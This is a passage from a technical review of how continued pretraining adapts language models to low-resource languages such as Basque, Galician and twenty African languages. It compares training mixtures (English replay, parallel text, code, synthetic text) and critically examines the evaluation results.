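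Almost all of that loss happened at the beginning. Without English, Copain accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, then slowly recovered less than half of what it had lost. With English, it fell a little over the first 2,000 steps and then held steady.

The same break appears in the exam answers when they are measured by probability instead of accuracy. In the mixed run, the early gap between wrong and right answer letters opened because the perplexity of the wrong ones rose while that of the right ones held steady or fell slightly. In the Basque-only run, the perplexity of both spiked in the first few steps, together with the Copain collapse, and the gap stayed small. The cause of the Basque-only run's failure to gain accuracy around step 3,000 therefore lies some thousands of steps earlier.

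Elhady and colleagues connect this to how far the weights moved. For each layer they took the Euclidean distance between its current and its original weights, then averaged over the layers:

shift at step t = average over layers of ‖W_t − W₀‖

After 100 steps, the shift was seven times as large without English as with it, and after 1,000 steps it was fifteen times as large. The Basque-only model moved further in its first ten steps than the mixed one did in all 10,000. The proposed explanation is that an abrupt switch to a barely known language produces large corrections, which damage the model's ability to learn from a prompt before it has learned much Basque, and that including some English makes the switch less abrupt.

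The explanation is plausible, but the measurements are surprisingly extreme. The learning rate in these runs rises over the first 1,000 steps, so the first ten steps should be among the smallest early in training. It is also strange that swapping a fifth of the tokens would make the weights move only a fifteenth as far. Someone should repeat the measurement before relying much on the exact ratios.

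### Doing without English

If the harm occurs only at the start of training, English should matter only then. The team tested this by mixing in English for the first 1,000 steps and using only the target language for the remaining 9,000, which is called curriculum learning. They ran the same experiment on Arabic and Indonesian, with about as much text as for Basque. Each cell in the table gives the exam score, then Copain accuracy, both in percent.

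| Language and Llama 2 size | Base model | English throughout | English in the first 1,000 steps | Weight averaging, no English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque, 7B | 27.4 / 44.7 | 34.1 / 43.4 | 35.1 / 42.9 | 34.9 / 42.7 |
| Basque, 13B | 29.5 / 49.2 | 42.5 / 47.8 | 42.4 / 46.3 | 41.4 / 43.0 |
| Arabic, 7B | 32.5 / 44.7 | 34.3 / 32.6 | 34.5 / 39.7 | 33.4 / 42.8 |
| Indonesian, 7B | 26.7 / 44.7 | 30.8 / 30.8 | 29.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 33.3 |

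Including English text for only the first 1,000 steps, a tenth of the run, gave about the same exam results as including it throughout. Perplexity in the target language was slightly better in all four cases, perhaps because the model saw more text in that language. The experiment did not include a model given English text only after those steps, so it leaves open whether adding English later would also help.

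*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different schedule, in which the training program decides at each step how much old text to include. It scores each candidate passage by how much the current model's loss exceeds a reference model's loss. For old text, the reference is the original model, so the score measures how much has been forgotten. For new text, the reference is a model already specialised in that text, so the score measures how much is left to learn. The highest-scoring half of the candidates go into the next batch. At the start nothing has been forgotten, so old text scores zero and new text dominates. In the German runs on Nvidia's 12-billion-weight Nemotron model, the share of old text rose as forgetting set in, and old text made up 24% of the training overall.

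On that evidence, replay matters more as training goes on, whereas the Basque runs needed it most at the start. Both can be true. The web has far more text in German than in most languages, so switching to it presumably disrupted the model much less than switching to Basque disrupted Llama 2. Thede and colleagues also measured forgetting as rising loss on general text and falling scores on multiple-choice tests, which might not detect a collapse of in-context learning in the first few steps. Their method cannot act in advance, because it adds old text only once forgetting is measurable.

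The second remedy drops English altogether and restrains the weights directly. After a training step, the program replaces the weights with a mixture of the old ones and the new ones, a technique called an exponential moving average:

weights kept = 0.92 × weights before + 0.08 × weights after

The team averaged the weights at every step for Basque and Indonesian, and at every tenth step for Arabic, where the "before" weights came from ten steps earlier. Exam scores came within two points of those with English. The score on school mathematics in Basque reached 5.60%, better than with Basque alone but well below the mixed run's 9.60%. Combining averaging with early English scored 33.0% on the Basque exams, worse than either method alone, presumably because the two together limited changes to the weights too much.

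The averaging result is puzzling. If the program averages at every step, the formula keeps 8% of each ordinary step, which should have much the same effect as cutting the peak learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 8 × 10⁻⁶. But in a preliminary test, training on Basque alone at 1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly the same rate, gave a perplexity of 8.29, an exam score of 27.42% and a Copain score of 29.43%, all far worse than with averaging. Perhaps the preliminary runs were shorter, or the averaging code did something other than the printed formula. As it stands, the curriculum experiment is more dependable than the averaging experiment.

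LoRA, the third option, restrained the weights even more than adding English did, which fits the finding that the model kept its in-context learning but learned little Basque. This result is not typical of LoRA. *Reading the News* (Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2026) adapted Mistral's Ministral 3 models to Swedish journalism, using a mixture that also contained English, code and general Swedish. With the 3-billion-weight model, LoRA moved the weights less than half as far as full training did (a relative distance of 0.08 against 0.18) and scored practically the same on the paper's news tasks. With the 8-billion-weight model, LoRA also raised the score on a test of facts about Sweden from 20.62 to 42.24, so a restrained model can evidently still learn new facts. On a set of general Swedish tests it scored 57.39, close to the base model's 58.73, while full training dropped to 45.86. Ministral's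 Swedish was far better to begin with than Llama 2's Basque, which may be why restraining its weights did so little harm.

### How much depends on a weak starting point

Elhady and colleagues also repeated the basic comparison of training with and without English on larger and newer base models. As with the Arabic and Indonesian runs, scores are available only from before and after training, so they cannot show whether text prediction improved before test answers, as it did in Basque. All figures are percentages.

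| Language and base model | Exams: base | Target language only | With English | Copain: base | Target language only | With English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque, Llama 2 7B | 27.4 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 44.7 | 20.1 | 43.4 |
| Basque, Llama 2 13B | 29.5 | 35.2 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 29.4 | 47.8 |
| Basque, Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 54.8 | 55.8 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| Basque, Gemma 2 9B | 42.2 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
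| Arabic, Llama 2 7B | 32.5 | 32.7 | 34.3 | 44.7 | 23.8 | 32.6 |
| Indonesian, Llama 2 7B | 26.7 | 26.9 | 30.8 | 44.7 | 27.3 | 30.8 |

Including English in the training data helped in every row, and perplexity was nearly the same with and without it. With Llama 3.1 the benefit almost vanished. It scored 55.75% with English and 54.84% without, a gap well within the variation between repeated runs. Training on Basque alone also hardly hurt its in-context learning. The team thinks the switch was less abrupt because Llama 3.1 could already predict Basque fairly well, and that English tends to help more when the base model is weaker in the new language.

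The table supports the team's explanation only loosely. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 started out better at Basque than the smaller Llama 2, yet it gained more from English, 7.3 points compared with 5.3. Google's Gemma 2 started at almost the same exam score as Llama 3.1 and still gained 3.4 points from English. Arabic made up nearly as small a share of Llama 2's training data as Basque did, but the gain there was only 1.7 points. Other research is consistent with the team's explanation, however. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a finding by Kotha and Liang that replaying general pretraining text improves performance on the new material itself, and does so more when the original training contained less of that material.

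Including English in the mixture did not preserve in-context learning in Arabic or Indonesian. Copain fell to 32.6% in Arabic and 30.8% in Indonesian, about what random guessing from the list would score, yet English still improved the exam scores. In Indonesian it improved them by nearly four points, although the Copain scores differed by only three and a half. When English was included only early in training, Arabic kept much more of its Copain score but did no better on the exams. Preserving in-context learning explains much of the Basque result, but some of the benefit of English must come from something else.

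In the Swedish news experiment, a strong starting point was not enough by itself. Ministral 3 3B averaged 39.73 on the news tasks before training. After 8,000 steps on news articles alone, its score dropped to 36.98, even though it had just been trained on millions of articles of the kind used in the tests. When Borggren and colleagues gave a tenth of the mixture to code, English or general Swedish, the score was about 40 in each case, and with all three it reached 41.48. Since general Swedish worked as well as English, varied text may have mattered more than text in the model's old language. The Swedish and Basque cases are not quite comparable, because the news articles are much narrower than the Basque corpus, which includes web pages and an encyclopedia.

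Elhady and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that English was the only other language they mixed in. A well-documented language with closer ties to Basque, such as Spanish, might have served Basque speakers as well or better, but their experiments can't show whether it would. Later experiments explore this question further with many bilingual mixtures, and with code and mathematics.

Current Basque projects include some English anyway, but less of it. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) trained three newer base models on 3.5 billion tokens of Basque and 0.3 billion of English, about 8% of the mixture. Their peak learning rate was a tenth of the one Elhady and colleagues used. On a broader set of Basque tests, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.37% to 60.63%, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B from 51.02% to 67.56%, and Qwen3 14B from 55.57% to 70.77%. All three also improved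 by two to three points on the English tests. Every run included English, so the study can't show whether it was necessary for these models.

The choice of base model mattered far more than the English. Etxaniz and colleagues trained all three sizes of Llama 2 on the same Basque mixture and tested them on seven sets of Basque questions, where guessing averages 30.7%. Before this training, the models scored close together, with 32.1% for 7 billion weights, 34.2% for 13 billion and 35.9% for 70 billion. Afterwards they scored 40.9%, 50.1% and 61.1%. The largest model had presumably learned much more from its English training but could use almost none of it in Basque until it had seen enough Basque text. After the Basque training, it scored 60.7% on the language certificate exams, against 56.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, a leading commercial model at the time, but it trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 25 points in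 reading comprehension.

Some recent models are still weak in Basque on the tests that depend most on the language. According to the model card for HiTZ's *Latxa Qwen3.5 4B*, the unadapted Qwen3.5 4B scored 54.0% on school mathematics in Basque but only 34.8% on the certificate exams. After adaptation, it scored 62.8% and 61.6%. The developers also trained it on Catalan, Galician and instruction data, so the gains can't be attributed to Basque text alone, but the larger gain was again on the test of the language itself.

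### What exam scores miss

Every downstream result in the Basque, Arabic and Indonesian comparison comes from multiple-choice questions, except for one school mathematics test. A model can score badly on such questions for reasons unrelated to the language. Gemma 2 scored 25.6% on the public-service questions, about what guessing would give, but answered more than half of the reading and trivia questions correctly. A mismatch between the model and the prompt format seems a likelier cause than total ignorance of Basque administration. The low score also reduces the average used in the comparison.

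Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that readers notice. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) compared ways to train Llama 3.1 8B. They had about 1,680 Basque speakers write prompts and choose the better of two anonymous answers, collecting 12,890 judgments in two weeks. Basque text made the largest difference, adding up to 12 points of test accuracy and more than 300 points on the human ranking. When the team trained the chat version on Basque text, adding examples of instructions and responses, in English or Basque, barely changed the test scores but raised the human ranking by nearly 100 points. The team attributes this to the model forgetting less of its ability to follow instructions.

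Models that did better on the Basque tests also tended to rank higher with the judges, with a rank correlation above 0.80. The tests detected large differences in how much Basque a model knew, but largely missed whether a model had forgotten how to follow instructions, which English training data is also supposed to prevent. The one-point gap in exam scores with Llama 3.1 therefore doesn't show whether Basque speakers would find the two models equally good to use, and Elhady and colleagues did not ask any.

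## Thirty languages and 36 training mixtures: classification against generation

Nearly all the Basque evidence comes from tests in which the model picks an answer from a list. *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested every adapted model on choosing a topic and on writing a translation. Some kinds of training text that helped with choosing a topic seriously harmed translation.

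### Three base models, four mixtures

The team started from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Viking 7B, a model pretrained mainly on Nordic languages, English and code. It chose 14 training languages, including Chinese, Marathi, Zulu, Khmer and Māori, and sorted them into three groups that earlier research had labelled "altruistic", "selfish" and "stagnant". In 36 runs, it trained each base model on each group with four data mixtures: monolingual text, parallel text, and each of these with program code added.

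The monolingual text came from web pages on which a language-identification program had assigned every sentence to the same language. Each example of parallel text was a single sentence pair, written as the name of one language, a sentence in it, the name of a second language, and the translation. In the runs with code, a third of the tokens were code.

These runs are small. Each group had roughly 100 million tokens of text, which the model saw twice. The Basque runs processed the same total, about 200 million tokens, in their first 200 of 10,000 steps. Li and colleagues compared the models only before and after training, so their results don't show the order in which the models learned things.

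For classification, they used SIB-200, in which the model sorts news headlines into seven topics, so random guessing gets 14% accuracy. For generation, they had the model translate FLORES-200 sentences and scored the translations with BLEU. Their main comparison covers only translation into English.

### Parallel text helped classification and hurt translation

The table gives classification accuracy in percent. The high-resource languages are just Chinese and German.

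| Base model | Languages | Before training | Monolingual text | Parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | high-resource | 76.6 | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| | medium | 65.9 | 52.5 | 64.1 |
| | low-resource | 56.9 | 52.0 | 62.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | high-resource | 37.8 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| | medium | 20.6 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| | low-resource | 17.4 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| Viking 7B | high-resource | 34.8 | 26.0 | 36.6 |
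| | medium | 23.9 | 24.0 | 29.7 |
| | low-resource | 17.6 | 21.3 | 29.3 |

For low-resource languages, parallel text raised classification accuracy on all three base models, by 3 to 12 points. It also beat monolingual text at every resource level on Llama 3.1 and Viking, but not on Llama 2. Monolingual text lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy at every resource level, by 13 points in the middle group. Evidently, even a short training run can reduce the accuracy of a model that already classifies well.

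In translation, by contrast, training on parallel text led to lower scores than training on monolingual text for every base model and resource level. From Chinese and German into English, Llama 3.1 scored 27.97 BLEU before continued training, 25.52 after monolingual text and 7.47 after parallel text. Llama 2 scored 24.60 after monolingual text and 14.12 after parallel text.

Oddly, training on translations ruined translation, and most of the explanation is visible in the outputs. When asked to translate an English sentence about diabetic mice into Chinese, one model wrote a correct Chinese sentence. It then added the word "Marathi", a colon, and a loose retelling of the sentence in Marathi that drifted into remarks about sugar. Marathi was in the same training group as Chinese. The model had learned from the training format to follow a sentence with the name of another language and the same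 sentence in that language, and it continued this pattern when asked only for a Chinese translation.

Extra text after a translation lowers BLEU sharply, because it makes the output longer and matches nothing in the reference. A good translation followed by an equally long stretch of Marathi loses about half its score. If the translations were as good as before, outputs 3.4 times too long would be enough to lower BLEU from 25.5 to 7.5. So the low scores may mostly reflect a failure to stop generating after the translation.

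The parallel mixtures may also have lacked English. The altruistic group had ten language pairs, exactly the number that five languages can form among themselves, while the monolingual mixtures included English. If the pairs left English out, Li and colleagues tested these models on writing a language that was no longer in their training data.

Other work suggests that parallel text is not itself the problem. A larger follow-up from the same group, *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), packed ten pairs from the same two languages into each document, one pair to a line, and mixed these documents with monolingual text in 500 languages. The mixture with parallel text improved translation, most of all for low-resource languages. The run with parallel text was also longer, at 671 billion tokens against 419 billion,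 so the improvement can't be attributed to parallel text alone. *OpenSeal* (2026) adapted an English-only model to Southeast Asian languages and found that training on parallel text alone worked best of the strategies it compared. Trained on 34.7 billion tokens, its model translated better than competing models trained on 200 and 400 billion.

Translation also depends on text that contains two languages when a model is pretrained from scratch. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues removed the 2% of a web corpus that was bilingual, and translation BLEU fell by 56%.

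Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, tested their models every 20 billion tokens during training. They trained small models from scratch on English and French, one on separate documents and one on documents joined to their translations. The two never differed by more than 1.64 points on a set of understanding tests. On translation, the joined-document model led for 60 billion tokens, fell to 0.24 BLEU at 80 billion, and was ahead again at 100 billion. A model is unlikely to forget French and relearn it that fast. It seems more likely that its output habits changed and that BLEU is very sensitive to them.

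Ending training on ordinary text made the output more stable. At 120 billion tokens, the model that had spent the last 20 billion on separate documents scored 34.03, compared with 19.25 for one trained on separate documents throughout. In English and Swahili, the understanding average was 50.11% regardless of the order of the two phases, but the model scored 13.18 BLEU when training ended on separate documents and 1.54 when it ended on joined documents.

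### Slips inside a sentence

In the Marathi example, the model keeps writing after it has finished its answer. Models also switch language mid-sentence. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) measures language mixing in general by the share of words in the right language and by the share of sentences with at least 90% of their words in the right language. The two measures can give very different results. If one word in eight is foreign in every sentence, the first gives 87.5% and the second gives zero. Neither measure separates accidental switches from proper names or loanwords.

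*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) used translation prompts chosen to provoke language switching in Qwen3 8B and examined the points where the model was liable to switch. A token in the wrong language ranked first 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was in the top three 99% of the time. Because a suitable token was nearly always available, the paper blocks tokens from unwanted languages during generation instead of changing the weights.

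### What program code added

Li and colleagues found that adding code to monolingual text raised classification scores. On medium-resource languages, Llama 3.1 rose from 52.5% to 62.8% and Llama 2 from 26.8% to 34.4%. On low-resource languages, Viking rose from 21.3% to 28.7%.

According to the paper, code helps classification but slightly harms generation. In its results, the harm appears mainly on Llama 3.1, whose BLEU fell from 25.52 to 25.35 on high-resource languages and from 18.59 to 17.62 on medium-resource ones. Viking translated better with code at all three resource levels, and Llama 2 improved a little on Chinese and German.

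It is not clear why training on code helps models classify headlines in languages such as Khmer. Li and colleagues call code a scaffold for learning representations, and other researchers credit it with supporting reasoning. A simpler explanation is that pretraining already included code, so training on more of it helps preserve existing abilities, much as English did in the Basque runs. On high- and medium-resource languages, Llama 3.1 still classified worse after continued training on monolingual text and code than before it, as expected if code mainly limits the damage. The runs with code were also 50% longer than those without, and no run used the same amount of extra ordinary text, so the effect of code can't be separated from that of longer training. In the Swedish news experiment, code, English and general Swedish all helped about equally.

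### Altruistic, selfish and stagnant languages

The three labels come from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Vocabulary Sharing Facilitates Multilingualism in LLaMA?*. They took the first LLaMA model and, for each of 101 languages, trained only its embeddings on up to 10,000 sentence pairs translated from English. Then they measured translation from English into the trained language, and into Afrikaans and Romanian as stand-ins for all the others. For scores above a small threshold, the gain was

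gain = score after ÷ score before − 2

so a language counted as improved only if its score had more than doubled. Selfish languages improved themselves and not the others. Altruistic ones improved the others and not themselves, stagnant ones improved neither, and a fourth kind, "reciprocal", improved both.

If the labels describe the languages themselves, training on an altruistic language should also help its relatives in other experiments. Li and colleagues tested this by classifying headlines in 25 languages related to the ones they trained on, such as Hindi and Nepali for Marathi. The results matched the label in 3 of the 36 runs. Training on altruistic languages lowered accuracy on their relatives in 10 of 12 runs, more often than with either of the other groups. Training Viking on parallel text in the supposedly stagnant languages raised its score by 78% on those languages and by 26%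 on their relatives. These relative gains look large partly because the starting scores were close to guessing.

Which base model was used predicted the effect on related languages much better than the label did. With Llama 3.1, related languages lost 4% to 44% of their starting accuracy in all 12 runs.

The labels were already unreliable, because they depended on which collection of sentence pairs was used to assign them. Li and colleagues used the labels from a single collection, Lego-MT. Yuan and colleagues had repeated the sorting with other collections, and Belarusian was labelled selfish with Lego-MT, altruistic with news commentary and stagnant with transcripts of TED talks. Of the 14 training languages, only Marathi kept its label across all the collections.

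It is also unclear what altruism measured. Before tuning, LLaMA scored 3.6 on translation into Romanian, although its pretraining had included the Romanian Wikipedia. After tuning on English and Khmer, it scored 21.3 on Romanian, while its Khmer score fell from 1.1 to 0.1. Yuan and colleagues credit the tokens that altruistic languages share with English. But they also report that the untuned model's main error was copying the English source, and almost any set of sentence pairs could teach it to translate instead. If so, Khmer helped Romanian only by providing examples of the task.

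### Why choosing might come before writing

There is good reason to expect classification to improve before generation. To classify a headline, the model has to rank one topic above six others, without producing a word of the language. Recognising one word, such as "minister" or "goalkeeper", may be enough. To generate text, the model has to rank the right token above the rest of its vocabulary at every step, and Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,256 entries. Each wrong token also becomes part of the text the model continues from. If a model slips into another language on one token in a hundred, a 50-token answer has about a 40% chance of containing a slip.

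Bajwa (2025), in *MALT*, tried to separate the two abilities in Urdu. The method rests on evidence that models trained mostly on English work out an answer in something close to English and convert it in the last layers. Bajwa averaged a late layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) over a set of Urdu questions and over the same questions in English, and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction d. Removing that direction from each activation R gives

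R′ = R − (R · d) d

and the model then tends to answer the Urdu question in English. With Llama 3.2 3B, a bilingual judge rated 11.6% of the ordinary answers fluent and relevant, against 55% of the altered ones. With Gemma 2 2B the figures were 0% and 15.6%. So the small Llama understood many questions that it could not answer in Urdu. Its understanding had limits too, and the failures include a question about reducing plastic waste that the model took to be about photographs.

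These results do not show that classification improves earlier than generation during training. Sorting headlines into seven topics is easy, and scores on a hard multiple-choice exam might improve later than scores on an easy writing task. The generation scores in the main comparison of the 36 runs are for English, which the base models could already write, so they provide little evidence about learning to write Khmer or Zulu. A cleaner experiment would use the same sentences for both tasks, asking the model first to pick the right translation from several and then to write it.

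The test method can produce a gap by itself. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured the same linguistic knowledge both from the probabilities a model assigns and from its replies to a prompt. For Google's Gemma 3 base models in the best-documented languages, accuracy measured from probabilities was 47 points higher at 1 billion weights and 7 points higher at 27 billion. In the languages with the least text, the gap was small at every size because accuracy was little better than chance even when measured from probabilities.

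### Scoring Galician apart from the task

In Galician, classification and generation diverged in the opposite direction. In *Continued Pretraining and Interpretability-Based Evaluation for Low-Resource Languages*, Rodríguez, Paniagua Suárez and colleagues (2025) adapted Llama 3.1 8B several times, using a small corpus of 348 million tokens, two thirds of them Galician, and a large one with several billion tokens in each of five languages. Some of the runs on the small corpus also included example tasks with answers. Again, the models were scored only before and after training.

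| Model | Reading comprehension (guessing: 25%) | Choosing a story's ending (guessing: 50%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 80.7% | 68.0% | 2.6 |
| Small corpus | 43.1% | 65.6% | 14.7 |
| Large corpus | 32.0% | 71.3% | 20.8 |
| Small corpus, few kinds of task | 56.3% | 69.0% | 22.7 |
| Small corpus, many kinds of task | 50.0% | 68.6% | 3.1 |

With raw text alone, translation rose while reading comprehension fell by 38 points with the small corpus and 49 with the large one. The reading and story tests, which both involve choosing an answer, did not move together either. In their usual form, the reading test requires the letter of an option, while the story test compares the probabilities of two endings. The training may have damaged the model's ability to answer with a letter more than its understanding of Galician, which would fit with the task examples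 repairing part of the loss. The translation scores also call for caution, because a BLEU of 2.6 is implausibly low for a model that knows Spanish and Portuguese, and the model trained on the widest range of tasks is almost back at that level.

Because task scores mix all this together, Rodríguez and colleagues also scored the quality of the Galician separately. Native speakers read 60 continuations of Galician texts from each of four models and counted errors of form, such as bad grammar. They also marked whether the content contradicted itself or the text before it. All three adapted models wrote substantially better Galician than the base model, including the large-corpus model whose reading comprehension had dropped to 32%. A serious weakness of the design is that each speaker judged only one model, so a model's good scores could come from a lenient judge.

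The team also tried to automate the judgement. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, it compared how improbable the model found each:

score = (S_wrong − S_right) ÷ larger of the two × 100

Here S is the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. A model that gives the right sentence a surprisal of 50 and the wrong one 60 scores about 17, and a negative score means the model assigns the wrong sentence a higher probability. This measure correlated poorly with the speakers' judgments, at below 0.25. It gave a negative score to one of the adapted models whose writing the speakers had found much better than the base model's. With only four models, though, one unusual result can sharply lower the correlation.

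A second measure, how well the model predicts the last word of a short passage, did no better, because the unadapted Llama 3.1 scored well on it. Rodríguez and colleagues treat that score as an error in the measure, since speakers found this model's Galician poor. But the score may be fair, because predicting one Galician word at the end of a correct passage is much easier than writing the passage.

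## Twenty African languages: what plain text adds and what it leaves out

Li and colleagues' 36 runs processed about 200 million tokens each. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, used more than a hundred times as much, about 26 billion tokens, to adapt open models to 20 African languages. They also varied what they mixed into the plain text. The main experiments use five base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and Qwen 3 8B and 14B. The latest version of the paper adds Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 4B.

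### Equal portions from unequal piles

The amount of text varies widely between these languages. The team collected 58 times as much Afrikaans (5.3 billion tokens) as Tswana (92 million). If they had simply pooled everything, Tswana would have made up about half a percent of the African text.

They used UniMax instead, which is meant to give every language the same number of tokens but limits how often a text may be repeated. A language with too little text to fill its portion gets as much as the limit allows, and the others share what is left. Twelve of the 20 African languages each received the full portion of 1.07 billion tokens, while the Tswana text, read four times, came to 368 million. The ratio between the largest and smallest languages fell from 58 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Equal portions still contain different amounts of content, because the tokenizer splits words into more pieces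 in some languages than in others.

English, French, Portuguese and Arabic each received a full portion too, as replay. Together they make up about 17% of the final mixture, which also contains three smaller ingredients:

- about a billion tokens each of Python code and educational web pages on mathematics;
- 324 million tokens of synthetic text, which GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, translated from English into 17 of the languages;
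- in some runs, 456 million tokens of parallel text, the best 4 million of a billion sentence pairs according to an automatic quality score.

The synthetic text covers ten subjects, such as health, history and travel. It also includes mathematics problems with worked solutions.

### The seven tests

AfriMGSM tests school mathematics, AfriMMLU exam knowledge, Belebele reading comprehension, AfriXNLI inference and SIB-200 topic classification. Injongo tests whether the model can recognise what a user is requesting. In the last test, the model translates FLORES sentences, and a scoring model trained for African languages rates the translations on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. Human translators produced AfriMGSM, AfriMMLU and AfriXNLI from English originals, so these three cover little local knowledge.

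Yu and colleagues scored the models only before and after training.

### What plain text changed

They compared mixtures on the two Gemma 3 models, using four of the tests. "Plain text" in the table means the web text in all 24 languages, including English.

| Gemma 3 model | Training mixture | Translation | Mathematics | Knowledge | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | none (base model) | 35.99 | 9.25 | 33.57 | 34.77 |
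| 4B | plain text | 62.72 | 10.68 | 35.41 | 40.76 |
| 4B | plain text, code, mathematics | 62.30 | 14.68 | 36.08 | 40.19 |
| 4B | the same plus synthetic text | 63.17 | 14.81 | 35.86 | 39.93 |
| 12B | none (base model) | 52.53 | 24.10 | 48.21 | 39.81 |
| 12B | plain text | 65.78 | 23.78 | 46.72 | 45.19 |
| 12B | plain text, code, mathematics, parallel text | 65.86 | 27.82 | 48.49 | 42.45 |
| 12B | plain text, code, mathematics, synthetic text | 66.23 | 30.87 | 48.46 | 44.57 |
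| 12B | all of these | 65.83 | 29.61 | 48.32 | 43.26 |

Plain text raised the small model's translation score by almost 27 points. That put it level with the 3.3-billion-weight version of NLLB, Meta's translation-only system, which scored 62.42. The training mixture had no added paired sentences (the Xhosa experiments give more detail on how a model learns translation that way). Inference scores rose by about six points on the small model and five on the large one. Mathematics and knowledge scores hardly changed on the small model. On the large one, mathematics fell by 0.3 points, which is too small to mean anything, and knowledge fell by 1.5 points, which may be a real drop.

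The team's explanation is that the model forgot some of its reasoning while reading large amounts of web text that covers few subjects. Their search for a good learning rate, which tried eight rates on the 4B model, supports this. Translation rose steadily from 46.4 at the lowest rate, 1 × 10⁻⁶, to 61.1 at the rate they chose, 5 × 10⁻⁵. Exam accuracy peaked at 37.2 at 1 × 10⁻⁵ and had fallen to 34.7 at the chosen rate. At 2 × 10⁻⁴ it was 27.5, not far above guessing. Writing in these languages evidently required large changes to the weights, while exam accuracy improved with small changes and fell with large ones.

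Part of the translation gain may have little to do with African languages. Unadapted Gemma 3 12B answered 91% of the Afrikaans reading questions correctly, but its translations from Afrikaans into English scored 11.5 on a measure of overlapping character sequences, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.2. A model that reads Afrikaans that well can surely translate it, so it probably failed to produce a clean translation in response to the prompt, a problem that any long training run might fix. The scores also depend on the software that runs the model. The adapted 4B model scored 63.17 for translation in this comparison and 54.95 in the paper's comparison of base models, and Yu and colleagues attribute such differences to the two programs they used. Scores are therefore comparable only within a table.

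### Code, mathematics and translated text

With code, mathematics and synthetic text added, the 12B model scored 30.87 in mathematics, compared with 24.10 before training and 23.78 after training on plain text alone. Its knowledge score returned to about its starting level.

On the 4B model, code and mathematics accounted for nearly all of the gain in mathematics, raising the score from 10.68 to 14.68. Synthetic text then added 0.13. Yu and colleagues write that code and mathematics improved the 4B model on all tasks compared with plain text, but their table doesn't support this. It shows gains in mathematics and knowledge, and declines in translation (62.72 to 62.30) and inference (40.76 to 40.19) that are small enough to ignore.

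The table has no 12B run with only code and mathematics added, so we can't tell how much of the seven-point gain came from the synthetic text. Replacing the synthetic text with parallel text lowered the score by three points. Yu and colleagues infer that larger models are more sensitive to noisy data, and adding parallel text to the best mixture did lower all four scores, by between 0.1 and 1.3 points. Another explanation is that the synthetic text contains worked mathematics problems in the African languages that closely resemble the test.

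The models probably did not learn any new mathematics. Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B scored 36.50 on the African mathematics test without any of this training, well above the best adapted model. The same base model therefore needed only some practice in working through problems step by step to solve many of these problems in Hausa or Zulu. The English mathematics pages may have given the adapted models the same kind of practice.

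Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Lugha-Llama*, had earlier tried a cleaner comparison, training Llama 3.1 8B in three runs of 10 billion tokens each. One run used WURA, a cleaned collection of text in 16 African languages and the same four large languages. The other two replaced 40% of WURA with English pages, educational in one run and on mathematics in the other.

Cutting the African text by 40% did not hurt the exam scores. Average accuracy on AfriMMLU across 16 African languages was 30.0% for the base model, 33.2% after training on WURA alone, 34.3% with educational English and 33.0% with mathematics. On AfriQA, which tests question answering in African languages with the help of retrieved text, the educational mixture scored lower than WURA alone (30.3 against 34.2), and the mathematical mixture scored highest (37.7). The results on the mathematics test are hard to interpret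 because no mixture averaged above 6%, and Llama 3.1 solved only 16.0% of the problems in English, compared with 53.5% when Yu and colleagues tested it. Something in the earlier test set-up must have lowered the scores.

To test whether the English pages help because of their language or their content, Buzaaba and colleagues had GPT-4o translate a sample of the educational pages into Swahili, which produced about 200 million tokens. They then did four short training runs of a billion tokens each and scored the resulting models on Swahili exam questions.

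| Training text | Swahili AfriMMLU |
|---|---|
| Swahili from WURA only | 41.0% |
| 60% WURA Swahili, 40% English educational pages | 42.6% |
| 60% WURA Swahili, 40% the same kind of pages in Swahili | 46.0% |
| Translated educational pages only | 43.8% |

The translated pages worked better than the English ones, and on their own they also worked better than ordinary Swahili web text. The team concludes that the content of the pages matters more than their language. The gaps are modest for a test of about 500 questions, which has a margin of error of roughly four points either way. But the conclusion fits the Basque results for Llama 3.1, which hardly needed English to keep its in-context learning. Buzaaba and colleagues also point out that many AfriMMLU questions contain symbols and names that look the same in every language, so a model that knows the subject in English can sometimes guess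 the answer without understanding the Swahili.

### Into the language and out of it

To see whether the gains hold for longer texts, Yu and colleagues had three adapted models translate ten-sentence passages of health articles between English and Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The score again measures overlapping character sequences. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 17.9 to 58.5 for translation from English and from 42.6 to 57.3 for translation into English.

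Llama already understood most Swahili, so it had little to learn for translating Swahili into English, and its score fell from 71.2 to 66.6. Its score for Zulu into English rose from 37.0 to 63.4. Translating from English into the African languages required it to produce words it had rarely seen, and scores for all five languages rose by at least 29 points.

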